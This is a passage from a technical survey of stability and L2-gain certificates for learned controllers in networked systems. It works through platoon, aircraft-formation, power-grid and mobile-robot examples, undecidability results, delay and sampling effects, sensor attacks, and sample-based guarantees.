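The problem shows up in the spectral radius when the network is infinite. Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück (2020), in *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections*, prove that with linear gains the condition is again a spectral radius below 1, now for an operator that acts on infinitely many signals. For an endless line with a gain of 1.47 per car, this radius is 1.47, whereas it is zero for every finite line. The condition also correctly rules out a gain of exactly 1, because small disturbances on all the cars can add up along the line even though one car's disturbance no longer grows.

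*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports finding no earlier rigorous proof of string stability for neural controllers in platoons, only work based on linearization or simulation. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a REN to each car's conventional controller. One theorem uses the small-gain condition to prove that each car is stable when the signal from the car ahead is zero. A separate theorem proves string stability under a further condition, assuming that one limit on the disturbance energy holds for every car.

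### Training with a shared Lyapunov condition

All of these certificates need a model or a proved bound for each agent. Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, try to avoid this by learning the storage functions from data. Each agent trains a *critic*, a network that estimates its future cost, and uses the estimate as a local Lyapunov function $L_i$. Their condition is that the sum $L=\sum_iL_i$ falls on average,

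$$\mathbb E\big[L(x_{k+1})-L(x_k)\big]\le-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[c(x_k)\big],$$

where $c$ is the squared tracking error and $\alpha$ is positive. During training, each agent sends the others one number per data sample, its own contribution to this inequality, and adjusts its policy until the total is negative. After training, the controllers do not communicate.

The method was tested on a simulated chemical process with two reactors and a separator, each with its own controller. From 100 random starting states, the temperatures and concentrations approached their targets within about an hour of simulated time. The process also settled faster than it did under a conventional predictive controller that used the process equations.

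The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The theorem assumes that the loop settles into a unique long-run distribution of states, and averages over it. But under that distribution the expected value of $L$ is the same at every step, so the left side is zero whatever $L$ is. The condition then reduces to zero average tracking error, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. In practice the algorithm averages over recorded episodes, which include the initial approach to the target, when $L$ falls even if the error never reaches zero. The method therefore gives a useful training signal but no L2 bound.

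### Adding and retraining agents

The certificates differ in how much of the network one has to check again after a change.

| Certificate | One agent can retrain alone if | Adding an agent requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gain matrix | its L2 bound does not increase | a new spectral radius |
| General dissipativity | it still satisfies its triple | a new network inequality |
| Passivity with power-conserving couplings | it stays passive with the same margin | a passivity proof for the new agent only |
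| Networked RENs | its gain limit stays the same | new limits for its neighbors and a new stability proof for the plants |
| Port-Hamiltonian controllers | its damping still covers the new $G$ | a passive enlarged plant and a new damping check |
| Learned Lyapunov sum | never, since all agents share one condition | retraining together |

The agents can avoid a global calculation on the gain matrix by agreeing that each row of $\Gamma$ must sum to at most 0.9, since each agent can check its own row. The largest output norm in the network is then at most ten times the largest entry of $b$, however many agents there are, so the rule also prevents growth along a line. In the all-to-all example, a fifth agent would raise every row sum from 0.9 to 1.2, and the others could admit it by reducing each coupling from 0.3 to 0.225. The rule is stricter than the spectral radius test. It rejects the pair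 with cross-gains 0.5 and 1.5, which that test accepts, unless the agents also agree on different weights for their signals.

A similar rule works for port-Hamiltonian controllers. The largest eigenvalue of $GG^\top$ is at most the largest absolute row sum of $G$ times its largest absolute column sum. If the agents keep both sums within agreed limits, each can choose enough damping without knowing the rest of $G$.

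The table assumes that the network is stopped while an agent retrains. An agent can also retrain during operation if the same local storage function proves the agent's L2 bound or triple for every weight setting, because the weighted sum for the network then stays the same.

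## Multi-agent experiments: aircraft formation, a power grid and mobile robots

Agents can learn separately even when a single computation certifies the whole network. Jin and Lavaei tested this in simulation on four aircraft flying in formation and on ten generators in a power grid. For each network, one SDP uses a model of the whole plant to test whether limits on how steeply each agent's policy may respond keep the network stable. The agents then train at the same time toward a shared objective, without knowing each other's policies.

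In both tasks a *nominal controller*, a conventional linear law, stabilizes the network and stays switched on. The learned actions add to its output.

### Four aircraft in formation

The aircraft model covers only sideways motion. Let $z$ be an aircraft's horizontal position, $\theta$ its roll angle and $a$ the sideways acceleration that its controls command. Then

$$\ddot z=a,\qquad \delta\,\ddot\theta=\sin\theta+a,$$

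with a coupling constant $\delta=0.1$. An inner loop on each aircraft steadies its speed and angle. The formation has 15 states: the speed, angle and angular rate of every aircraft, plus the three gaps between neighbors, measured relative to the desired spacing. The inner loops do not correct the gaps, which is why the formation needs a nominal controller.

Each learned policy observes only the gaps next to its own aircraft. The two aircraft at the ends have one such gap each, and the two in the middle have two each. Four actions and 15 states give 60 possible slopes, of which only 6 can be nonzero.

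Jin and Lavaei searched for the largest slope limit at which the SDP still had a solution, and repeated the search with more information about the policies each time. The table includes the results for the grid.

| What the SDP uses | Limit, four aircraft | Limit, ten generators |
|---|---|---|
| A Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each agent receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the signs of slopes observed in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

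At these limits the SDP can still prove an L2 bound, but it may be very large. For the one-state plant $\dot x=-x+u$, for example, the bound is 100 if the policy's slope can reach 0.99.

In a typical simulated maneuver, learning reduced the cost by about 30 percent, from 58.3 with the nominal controller alone to 41.0 with the learned policies, which were five-layer networks. The nominal controller is mainly meant to stabilize the formation, so a linear controller tuned for this cost might have done better than 58.3.

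Jin and Lavaei also trained linear policies and small networks with five hidden neurons. On average over three runs, the small networks learned fastest when the training loss included the smoothness penalties. Without the penalties, neither the small networks nor the linear policies explored effectively.

The policies stayed within the limit of 1.2 throughout training, so their certificate depends only on each agent observing its own gaps, which the policy design guarantees. The limit of 2.5, which was not needed here, depends on signs that Jin and Lavaei observed but did not prove.

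The aircraft model has a more serious problem. Dividing the angle equation by $\delta$ multiplies the sine by 10, so linearizing it leaves a remainder of $10(\sin\theta-\theta)$, but the printed state equation has $\sin\theta-\theta$. The SDP allows angles up to 90 degrees, where the slope of the sine falls to zero, and it describes the remainder only by the range of its slopes. Before any control, the effective coefficient of $\theta$ in the equation for $\ddot\theta$ therefore varies between 9 and 10 with the printed remainder, rather than between 0 and 10 with the correct one.

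If the coefficient can be zero, the SDP has no solution. To see why, subtract one equation of motion from the other:

$$\delta\,\ddot\theta-\ddot z=\sin\theta .$$

The command $a$ has dropped out, so only the sine can change the quantity $\delta\dot\theta-\dot z$. The certificate must also hold when the sine is replaced by a function that is always zero, because that function's slope lies within the permitted range. In that case $\delta\dot\theta-\dot z$ keeps its starting value whatever the controllers do, so an aircraft that starts with a nonzero value never comes to rest. Since Jin and Lavaei did find solutions, their limits seem to apply to aircraft with a tenth of the actual nonlinearity.

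A local sector would avoid the problem, because $\sin\theta$ is at least $0.64\,\theta$ for angles between zero and 90 degrees. Restricting the angles to 60 degrees would also work, since the slope of the sine is then at least 0.5. Either change would require solving the SDP again, and the limits could be lower.

### The New England grid

The other task uses the New England grid model with ten generators and 39 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. Each policy sets the mechanical power of one generator and observes the rotor angle and frequency of that generator and of those it can communicate with. The communication links form a star. Jin and Lavaei keep the sine terms of the power flow but omit its resistive part, which they consider small.

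The certificate covers angle differences up to 60 degrees. At that angle the slope of the sine is half what it is at zero, so the lines still pull the rotors together and the difficulty with the aircraft does not arise. However, Jin and Lavaei do not calculate how large a disturbance the grid can take before the angles leave this range.

Using the communication pattern raised the certified limit from 0.4 to 0.6. Jin and Lavaei call this a doubling, but it is a 50% increase. They then raised the limit to 1.1 by recording the slopes during training. For certain observations, each slope stayed either between $-0.1$ and 1 or between $-1$ and 0.1, so they gave the SDP one-sided ranges.

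If any slope in a trained policy is larger than 0.6, the certificate depends on these ranges. The rescaling step in training does not enforce them, because it limits only the size of the response, not its sign. An update could change a slope from 0.05 to $-0.3$ without exceeding the Lipschitz limit, and the policy would then be outside the certified set.

In a typical simulated disturbance, the learned policies cut the cost from 50.8 to 23.9. The nominal controller is again a weak baseline, since Jin and Lavaei assume only that it stabilizes the grid.

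In longer training runs, Jin and Lavaei compared policies trained without slope limits to two limited versions. One adjusted the smoothness penalty during training, and the other shrank the network's last layer whenever the policy exceeded the limit. The policies without limits performed slightly better at first, but their performance began to fall after about 500 iterations. Their Lipschitz constants kept growing, and they eventually lost all their improvement and destabilized the grid. The limited versions improved substantially on the nominal controller and remained much steadier.

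Limiting the slopes prevented the failure, which is good evidence that steep policies contributed to it. Jin and Lavaei suggest that noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to the step size may have started the decline. The runs are weaker evidence for the specific limit that the SDP certified, because a smoothness penalty, which does not prove stability, also prevented the failure. The runs also compared training with and without limits but did not test a series of different limits, so they do not show how far above 1.1 a policy could safely go.

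### Building in the signs: voltage control

A controller's architecture can guarantee the sign of the slope from an observation to an action, so nobody has to infer it from training data. If all the weights on the paths from the observation to the action are nonnegative and the activation functions never decrease, the action cannot fall when the observation rises. Cui, Jiang and Zhang restricted their frequency controllers to increasing functions for a similar reason.

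In voltage control, the signs alone can be enough to prove stability for a whole network. The inverters that connect solar panels to a distribution line can raise or lower its voltage by changing their *reactive power*, the part of an alternating power flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. In the usual linear model, a change $\Delta q$ in the reactive powers changes the voltages by $X\Delta q$, where $X$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Let $s$ be the vector of voltage deviations, and let each inverter adjust its reactive power at the rate $\dot q_i=-f_i(s_i)$, where $f_i$ is its own learned policy. Then $\dot s=-Xf(s)$, and the function $V=\tfrac12s^\top X^{-1}s$ satisfies

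$$\dot V=-\sum_i s_i\,f_i(s_i).$$

If every $f_i$ is increasing and passes through zero, $V$ falls whenever any voltage is off target. This requires no communication between inverters and no knowledge of $X$. If every $f_i$ also has slope at least $m > 0$, the loop's L2 gain from the rate at which loads move the voltages to the deviations $s$ is at most $1/(m\lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $X$.

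Digital inverters update in discrete steps, so the slopes again need an upper limit. For $s_{k+1}=s_k-Xf(s_k)$, the same $V$ decreases at every step if all slopes are positive and below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. When $N$ inverters are close together at the end of a line, $\lambda_{\max}$ is about $N$ times its value for one inverter, so the limit on each policy's slopes is about $N$ times lower. The argument also assumes that no inverter reaches its maximum reactive power, since an inverter at its maximum cannot correct a low voltage further.

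### Four mobile robots

Zakwan and colleagues applied the small-gain test to four simulated wheeled robots that had to reach their targets without hitting obstacles or each other. The robots are modeled on those in the Robotarium, a testbed that researchers can use remotely. The controller is an L2RU, the recurrent model whose L2 bound the designer sets in advance. Zakwan and colleagues give 18.573 as the robots' L2 bound, so the controller's bound must be below $1/18.573\approx0.0538$.

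A central controller receives the measurements from all four robots and commands the forward speed and turning rate of each. The robots do not affect each other physically, so the four together have the same L2 gain as one. Adding a fifth robot would therefore not change the controller's limit.

The controller has three layers with 11 internal states each. Training used 20 starting states and minimized the robots' distance from their targets, their control effort, and penalties for coming too close to an obstacle or another robot. In the simulation that Zakwan and colleagues plot, all four robots reach their targets without a collision.

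The collision avoidance comes entirely from the penalties. The penalty between robots begins when they are 18.5 cm apart, 2 cm more than the distance that counts as a collision. The L2 certificate holds for every weight setting, including those that drive two robots through each other, because robots can collide while every signal has finite energy.

The certificate has no margin. The printed controller bound is $1/18.571$, which gives a loop product of 1.0001, just above the permitted value. This is probably a rounding error and is easy to correct. But even with a bound of $1/18.574$, the certificate would guarantee only that the closed loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most about 345,000. Halving the controller's bound would reduce this limit to 37.

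Because the robots completed the task, Zakwan and colleagues conclude that the limit causes no appreciable loss of expressivity. They do not compare the controller with an unconstrained one, which might have been faster. A memoryless controller with a gain of 0.0538 would move a robot 1 meter from its target at no more than 5.4 cm/s. The real robots can reach 20 cm/s, according to *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which also used the Robotarium.

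The plant bound itself is harder to explain. In the printed robot model, a robot with position $(p,q)$ and heading $\theta$ receives a speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$. Over one time step of length $\tau$, its position and heading change by

$$\Delta p=\tau v\cos\theta,\qquad \Delta q=\tau v\sin\theta,\qquad \Delta\theta=\tau\omega .$$

This is an integrator, so it has no finite L2 bound, whichever combination of position and heading one measures.

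Zakwan and colleagues obtained 18.573 from an SDP based on incremental dissipativity. For this value to be valid, the plant in the calculation must have included something that pulls the robots back, such as a simple position controller. The pull could be weak, since for motion along a line, adding a velocity of $-0.0538$ times the distance from the target would give an L2 gain of about 18.6. The description of the experiment does not mention such a controller.

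Without one, the guarantee fails for some weight settings. For example, suppose a robot moves along a line with position $x$, speed $u$ and $x_{k+1}=x_k+\tau u_k$. The policies $u=-0.05x$ and $u=0.05x$ both respect the controller's limit, but the first brings the robot to its target and the second drives it away at increasing speed. If the simulation used the printed model, the robots reached their targets because of training, not because of the certificate.

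### From simulation to physical robots

Zakwan and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work. Yao, Han and Yin also tested their chemical process controllers only in simulation, as did Saccani and colleagues with their vehicle controllers.

The robot experiment in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* gives an idea of what would change on hardware, although it did not involve an L2 certificate. It tested a distributed controller that uses the distances between robots on 20 Robotarium robots, each about 11 cm wide, in a 3.2 by 2 meter arena. Performance was slightly worse than in simulation, which the thesis attributes to the smaller number of robots, the limited space, and unmodeled dynamics, such as finite acceleration and the inability of wheeled robots to move sideways.

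The experimenters doubled the distances fed to the controller and halved its output so that the robots' motion would fit in the arena. An L2 certificate would still hold, because the two factors cancel in the controller's gain. The robots' limited acceleration is a bigger problem. If the commanded speed rises steadily at the highest rate the robot can follow and then drops to zero, the robot takes as long to slow down as it took to speed up, so its actual speed has twice the energy of the command. The acceleration limit alone therefore has an L2 gain of at least $\sqrt2$. A small-gain proof would have to include this factor, and a controller bound just below $1/18.573$ would then be too large.

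The Robotarium also runs its own collision-avoidance protocol, which can override the controller's commands. If the protocol only slows robots down, the small-gain argument still holds, because the commands that reach the wheels are never larger than the controller's. If it can also move a stationary robot out of another's way, it adds motion that the controller did not command, which must count as a disturbance in the proof.

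*Lyapunov-Based L2-Stable PI-Like Control of a Four-Wheel Independently Driven and Steered Robot* (2026) tests a conventional controller with an explicit L2 bound on a single physical robot. The paper derives the L2 bound and a tuning rule from explicit bounds on the unmodeled dynamics. The controller resembles the standard proportional-integral design, with an added feedforward term. The robot followed its planned trajectories on horizontal and vertical surfaces.

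## What these certificates cannot decide and do not cover

### No algorithm can decide stability for every ReLU policy

The certificates described so far come from tests that can fail on a stable loop. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that global asymptotic stability is *undecidable* even for linear plants, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every loop whether it is stable. The result applies to loops of the form $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+B\pi(x_k)$, where $\pi$ is a ReLU network and all the matrix entries, weights and biases are rational numbers. Such a loop is *globally asymptotically stable* if every trajectory converges to zero and trajectories that start close to zero stay close.

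The proof builds on a 2001 theorem of Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis about saturated linear systems, $x_{k+1}=\mathrm{sat}(Dx_k)$, where sat cuts off each component at $-1$ and 1. They proved that the stability of these systems is undecidable. Proofs of this kind typically encode a computer program in the equations, so that a stability test would also answer a question about whether programs halt, which no algorithm can do in general. Korda observes that two ReLU neurons reproduce the saturation exactly:

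$$\mathrm{sat}(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)-1 .$$

With $A=0$ and $B=I$, the plant's next state equals its input, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer can make the closed loop identical to a given saturated system. An algorithm that decides stability for ReLU policies would therefore also decide it for saturated systems, and no such algorithm can exist.

Stability is undecidable even for continuous piecewise affine maps of only three variables, and a large enough ReLU network can represent any such map. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) uses this result to show that stability is also undecidable for model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimization problem, with three states and six inputs.

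Restricting the analysis to a bounded region does not remove the difficulty either. After one step, every trajectory of the saturated system lies in the box where all components are between $-1$ and 1, so deciding stability within this box is as hard as deciding it globally. Löfberg proves the corresponding result for predictive control.

Stability can be undecidable for smooth plants too. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) settled a question that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold posed in 1976. The proof, found with AI systems and formalized in the proof checker Lean, shows that no algorithm can decide from the coefficients of polynomial differential equations whether trajectories that start near an equilibrium stay near it, even for systems with only five variables. A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields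 is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proved that convergence from every state is also undecidable, even if every term in the equations is cubic. A computer can still confirm that one of these cubic systems is stable by trying certificates of increasing degree, because every stable system has one, but if the system is unstable, the search never ends.

### What a computer can still check

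A particular loop can still be proved stable even though stability is undecidable in general. Korda also gives a sound test that describes each ReLU neuron exactly. For input $z$, the neuron's output is the only $h$ that satisfies $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$. The test uses an SDP to search for a polynomial storage function of the state and the neuron outputs, and a similar SDP bounds the L2 gain. Raising the polynomial degree can let the test prove more loops stable. But no formula can give a sufficient degree for every stable loop, since solving the SDP at that degree would decide stability.

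In the experiments, this test certified every stable loop among randomly generated examples, using only quadratic storage functions. It took 59 seconds for 10 states and 500 neurons, and 46 seconds for 50 states and 10 neurons. The networks were random rather than trained, so the success rate may not hold for real policies, but it suggests that the hard cases are not typical.

Checking a proposed certificate on a bounded region is easier than finding one. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) checks Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks. Such a function is affine on each of finitely many polyhedra, so it is positive on a polyhedron if it is positive at the corners. Its slope is constant there, so branch and bound only has to check the plant's equations. The paper proves that the verification problem is co-NP-complete. A computer can therefore solve it in finite time, but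 every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The system $\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_2$ is globally stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a search over polynomials would fail at every degree.

Accepting a small numerical tolerance is another way to avoid undecidability. In *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) consider algorithms that answer either "stable" or "unstable under some perturbation of size $\delta$", where either answer is acceptable in borderline cases. They prove that this problem is decidable if both the region and the time span are bounded. The answer then applies only to that time span, whereas a Lyapunov function also covers all later times.

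### From the model to the machine

A certificate applies to a set of equations, which a real machine follows only approximately. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for verifying the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the drone's physical equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Extending a proof from this network to the drone would require a proved bound on the approximation error throughout the region the proof covers.

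**Actuator saturation.** An actuator clips any action that exceeds its maximum output. A small-gain certificate still holds under clipping, because clipping never makes a signal larger. A certificate based on slope ranges still holds if every range contains zero, since clipping replaces some slopes with zero. It fails if a range excludes zero, such as $-5$ to $-2$, which can certify a policy for an unstable plant.

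The remedy is to include the saturation in the analysis and certify a region. If the policy never commands more than $\nu$ times the actuator's limit, the actuator delivers at least $1/\nu$ of every command, so the saturation lies in the sector $[1/\nu,1]$. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* tried values of $\nu$ up to 5 for its LMI baseline, while its branch-and-bound method used the saturation function itself. Policies that reconstruct the disturbance from a model must put the clipped action into the model. Otherwise the reconstructed disturbance includes the undelivered part of the action, and the policy reacts to its own output.

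**Delay.** A constant delay shifts a signal without changing its energy, so the delay has an L2 gain of 1 and does not affect a small-gain certificate. Certificates that rely on the direction of the policy's response may not hold when there is a delay. For the plant $\dot x=-x+u$, the policy $u=-5x$ gives a stable loop that the small-gain test rejects and the slope test accepts, but a delay of more than 0.36 seconds makes this loop unstable.

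To certify such a loop, one can treat the effect of the delay as another component. If the delay is $\tau$, the loop is

$$\dot x=-6x+5v,\qquad v(t)=x(t)-x(t-\tau).$$

The signal $v$ is the integral of $\dot x$ over the last $\tau$ seconds, so its L2 norm is at most $\tau$ times that of $\dot x$. The L2 gain from $v$ to $\dot x$ is 5. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if $5\tau<1$, or $\tau<0.2$ seconds. The same bound holds if the delay varies within this range. In discrete time, a known delay of a few steps can be handled more simply by adding the last few actions to the plant's state.

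**Sampling.** A digital controller measures the plant at intervals and holds each action until the next measurement, so the age of the data behind the action grows from zero to one full interval and then resets. This is a varying delay, so the argument above also certifies the example for sampling intervals below 0.2 seconds. The exact limit is $\ln1.5\approx0.41$ seconds.

Many certificates use a discrete-time approximation of the plant instead. Junnarkar and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes the rate of change is constant during each step. With long steps, this can make an unstable loop look stable. Take the plant $\dot x=x+u$ and the policy $u=-4.5x$, with each action held for half a second. Euler's method multiplies the state by $-0.75$ at each step, but the correct factor is $-1.27$. The error is much smaller with the 0.01-second step that Junnarkar and colleagues use, but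 a complete proof would have to bound it. For linear plants, an exact discrete-time formula avoids this error.

**Missing dynamics.** Suppose the plant receives $u+\Delta(u)$ instead of $u$, where $\Delta$ is an unknown component with an L2 gain of at most $\alpha$. The gain from the policy's action to the observation can then be as large as $(1+\alpha)g_G$, so the small-gain condition becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,g_G\,g_\pi<1 .$$

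The aircraft policy of Takase and colleagues had a loop product of 0.918, so its certificate holds for errors of up to about 9 percent. As with the plant's gain, measurements alone give only a lower bound on $\alpha$.

A single number $\alpha$ describes some errors poorly. For example, an actuator with a short lag has an error close to zero at low frequencies but close to 100 percent at very high frequencies, where it barely responds, so $\alpha$ would have to be 1. An integral quadratic constraint with a filter can set a different error limit at each frequency.

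The error model of Junnarkar and colleagues does not cover actuator lag. It limits the error to 25 percent of the command at every moment, which allows for an actuator that is consistently up to 25 percent too strong or too weak. But a lagging actuator is still pushing when the command has returned to zero, and at that moment the model allows no error.

### Stable loops that perform badly or collide

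A finite gain can be too large to be useful, as with the aircraft's closed-loop bound of 374. A smaller bound does not always mean a better controller, because the calculation does not include the reward and the small-gain bound is smallest for a policy that does nothing.

Stability can conflict with safety. Suppose two robots on a line start at $-1$ and $1$ and have to swap places. Their positions change continuously, so they must meet on the way. A loop that brings both robots to their targets from every starting state must therefore make them collide from this one. In a plane they could go around each other, but an L2 certificate does not require them to.

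Proving that the state stays within a limit requires a set that lies inside the permitted region and that the state cannot leave. Yin and colleagues use an ellipsoid condition to limit the neurons' inputs, and the same condition works equally well for a limit on an angle or a frequency. Under a persistent disturbance, the L2 inequality alone does not guarantee that the state stays in such a set, so the proof needs a separate condition like the one Junnarkar and colleagues check.

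Proofs of obstacle avoidance usually use a *barrier function* $b(x)$, which is negative exactly at the forbidden states. If $\dot b\ge-\kappa b$ at every permitted state, for some positive $\kappa$, then $b$ cannot become negative and the loop never enters the forbidden region. This proves that the robots do not collide, but not that they reach their targets, since robots that never move also satisfy the condition.

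### Attacks on the sensors

An L2 certificate also limits what an attacker can achieve by falsifying measurements. Suppose the attacker adds a signal $d$, so that the policy receives $y+d$ and the action is $u=\pi(y+d)$. With the plant's initial-state term $\beta$, the bounds for signals cut off at time $T$ give

$$\|y\|_T\le g_G\|u\|_T+\beta\le g_Gg_\pi\big(\|y\|_T+\|d\|_T\big)+\beta .$$

The remaining steps are the same as in the small-gain proof and give

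$$\|y\|_2\le\frac{g_Gg_\pi}{1-g_Gg_\pi}\,\|d\|_2+\frac{\beta}{1-g_Gg_\pi}.$$

The factor in front of $\|d\|_2$ depends only on the loop product. It is 1 for a product of 0.5 and about 11 for the aircraft's 0.918. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the policy and adapts $d$ to the state, because the derivation uses only the norm of $d$. If the attack never stops, the same factor limits the long-run RMS output but not the peak output.

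Several kinds of attack fall outside this bound:

- **Scaled readings.** If an attacker multiplies every measurement by $1+\kappa$, the added signal $\kappa y$ grows with the output and has no fixed norm. The loop product grows by the same factor, so the aircraft's certificate covers this attack only up to about 9 percent.
- **Replayed readings.** An attacker who replaces the measurements with an old recording cuts the feedback loop. A stable plant then responds only to the recording, but a plant that needs the policy for its stability can diverge.
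- **False commands.** A signal added at the actuator enters the loop as a disturbance $w$. The relevant factor is then $g_G/(1-g_Gg_\pi)$, which is 374 for the aircraft.
- **Changed weights.** The certificate covers any policy that meets the gain limit, including one that an attacker trained to misbehave after a certain measurement. It no longer applies if someone changes the weights after the check and the new policy exceeds the limit.

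An attack within the bound can still be dangerous. A constant error in a robot's measured position can make the robot stop in the wrong place, possibly where another robot is standing. If the certificate is local, a large enough attack can also push the observations out of the region where the certificate holds.

### Certificates that allow temporary increases

A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can reach the upright position. It is hard to find a Lyapunov function that falls at every step of such a motion. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore require only that a weighted average of the next $M$ values be below the current one:

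$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x_k)\,V(x_{k+i})<V(x_k),\qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x_k)\ge1,$$

with nonnegative weights $\sigma_i$. If none of the next $M$ values were below $V(x_k)$, their weighted average could not be below it either. So $V$ must reach a lower value within $M$ steps, and the argument can start again from there.

A one-state example shows how much this helps. For the plant $x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, the optimal policy is stable if the discount factor is above $1/3$. The ordinary one-step test proves stability only for discount factors above 0.81. With $M=2$ this limit falls to 0.62, and it approaches $1/3$ as $M$ grows.

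For trained policies, Long and colleagues add a neural correction to the value function learned by reinforcement learning and train a second network to choose the weights. The condition held at all 10,000 randomly sampled test states for each of three pendulum policies, with $M=15$, and at all one million test states for two cart-pole swing-up policies, with $M=20$. A third cart-pole policy, trained with PPO, failed to stabilize the system from some starting states.

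These tests are strong evidence but not proofs. If 10,000 independent samples contain no violation, one can be 95 percent confident that violations occupy less than 0.03 percent of the sampled space. A region that small can still matter, because trajectories from a much larger region may end up in it. For example, the condition fails at any unwanted resting point, where $V$ does not change, but the violations may be confined to a tiny neighborhood of that point. The tests also exclude a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of exactly on it.

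Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only for small controllers that they trained together with the certificate. These controllers had two or four layers of eight neurons. The weights $\sigma_i$ were constants, and the verifier was again α,β-CROWN.

| System | Certified volume, $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
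| Drone in a vertical plane | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Three steps doubled the certified region for the pendulum but added only about 10 percent for the other two systems, and verification took longer. The pendulum's certified areas are not comparable with those of Junnarkar and colleagues, because the motor here is eight times as strong.

The weaker condition also weakens the safety guarantee, because $V$ can rise temporarily and the state can leave the certified region before it returns. The formal check guarantees only that the state stays within a larger box. The method also assumes no disturbances, so it gives no L2 bound.

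### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* aims to do without a model of the plant. It uses $M$ recorded runs of $T$ steps and a function $L$ of the state that satisfies $0\le L(s)\le\alpha_2c(s)$, where $c(s)$ is the squared distance from the target, cut off at a maximum $\bar c$. The theorem has two main conditions. On average over all runs and steps,

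$$L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)+\alpha_3\,c(s_t)$$

must be at most $-\epsilon$, with positive $\alpha_3$ and $\epsilon$. The runs must also be long enough that

$$T^{1-\gamma}\ge\frac{(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\,\bar c}{\epsilon},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the probability that the mean squared distance goes to zero, and this bound approaches 1 as $M$ and $T$ grow.

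No set of runs can satisfy both conditions, so the guarantee never applies. Summing the expression over a run cancels the intermediate values of $L$ and leaves $L(s_{T+1})-L(s_1)$ plus nonnegative terms. The total is therefore at least $-\alpha_2\bar c$, and the average over $T$ steps is at least $-\alpha_2\bar c/T$, so $\epsilon$ can be at most $\alpha_2\bar c/T$. But the condition on the length of the runs requires $\epsilon$ to be at least $(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c/T^{1-\gamma}$, which is always larger.

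With the published settings of $\epsilon=0.0001$, $\bar c=1000$, $\alpha_3=0.005$ and $\alpha_2$ at least 0.01, the conditions would require at least 150,000 steps per run, but training used 20 runs of 250 steps. Longer runs would not help, because the largest possible $\epsilon$ shrinks as $T$ grows.

On a simulated cart-pole, the new algorithm, L-REINFORCE, balanced the pole from several starting states, while standard REINFORCE left the pole oscillating and did not bring the cart to its target position. But the learned policy chooses at random between forces of $-10$, 0 and 10 newtons, each with positive probability. It would keep pushing the cart even if the pole were perfectly balanced, so the mean squared distance cannot go to zero under this policy.

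Finitely many runs can support a claim about runs of the same length. If 20 independent runs all stay within their limits for 250 steps, one can be 95 percent confident that the probability of a new run failing is below 14 percent. Lowering this bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The calculation needs no model, and runs on the real machine include its saturation, delays and any dynamics missing from a model. The bound applies only if the starting states and disturbances in new runs come from the same distribution as those in the recorded runs, so it may not hold when an attacker chooses the disturbances.
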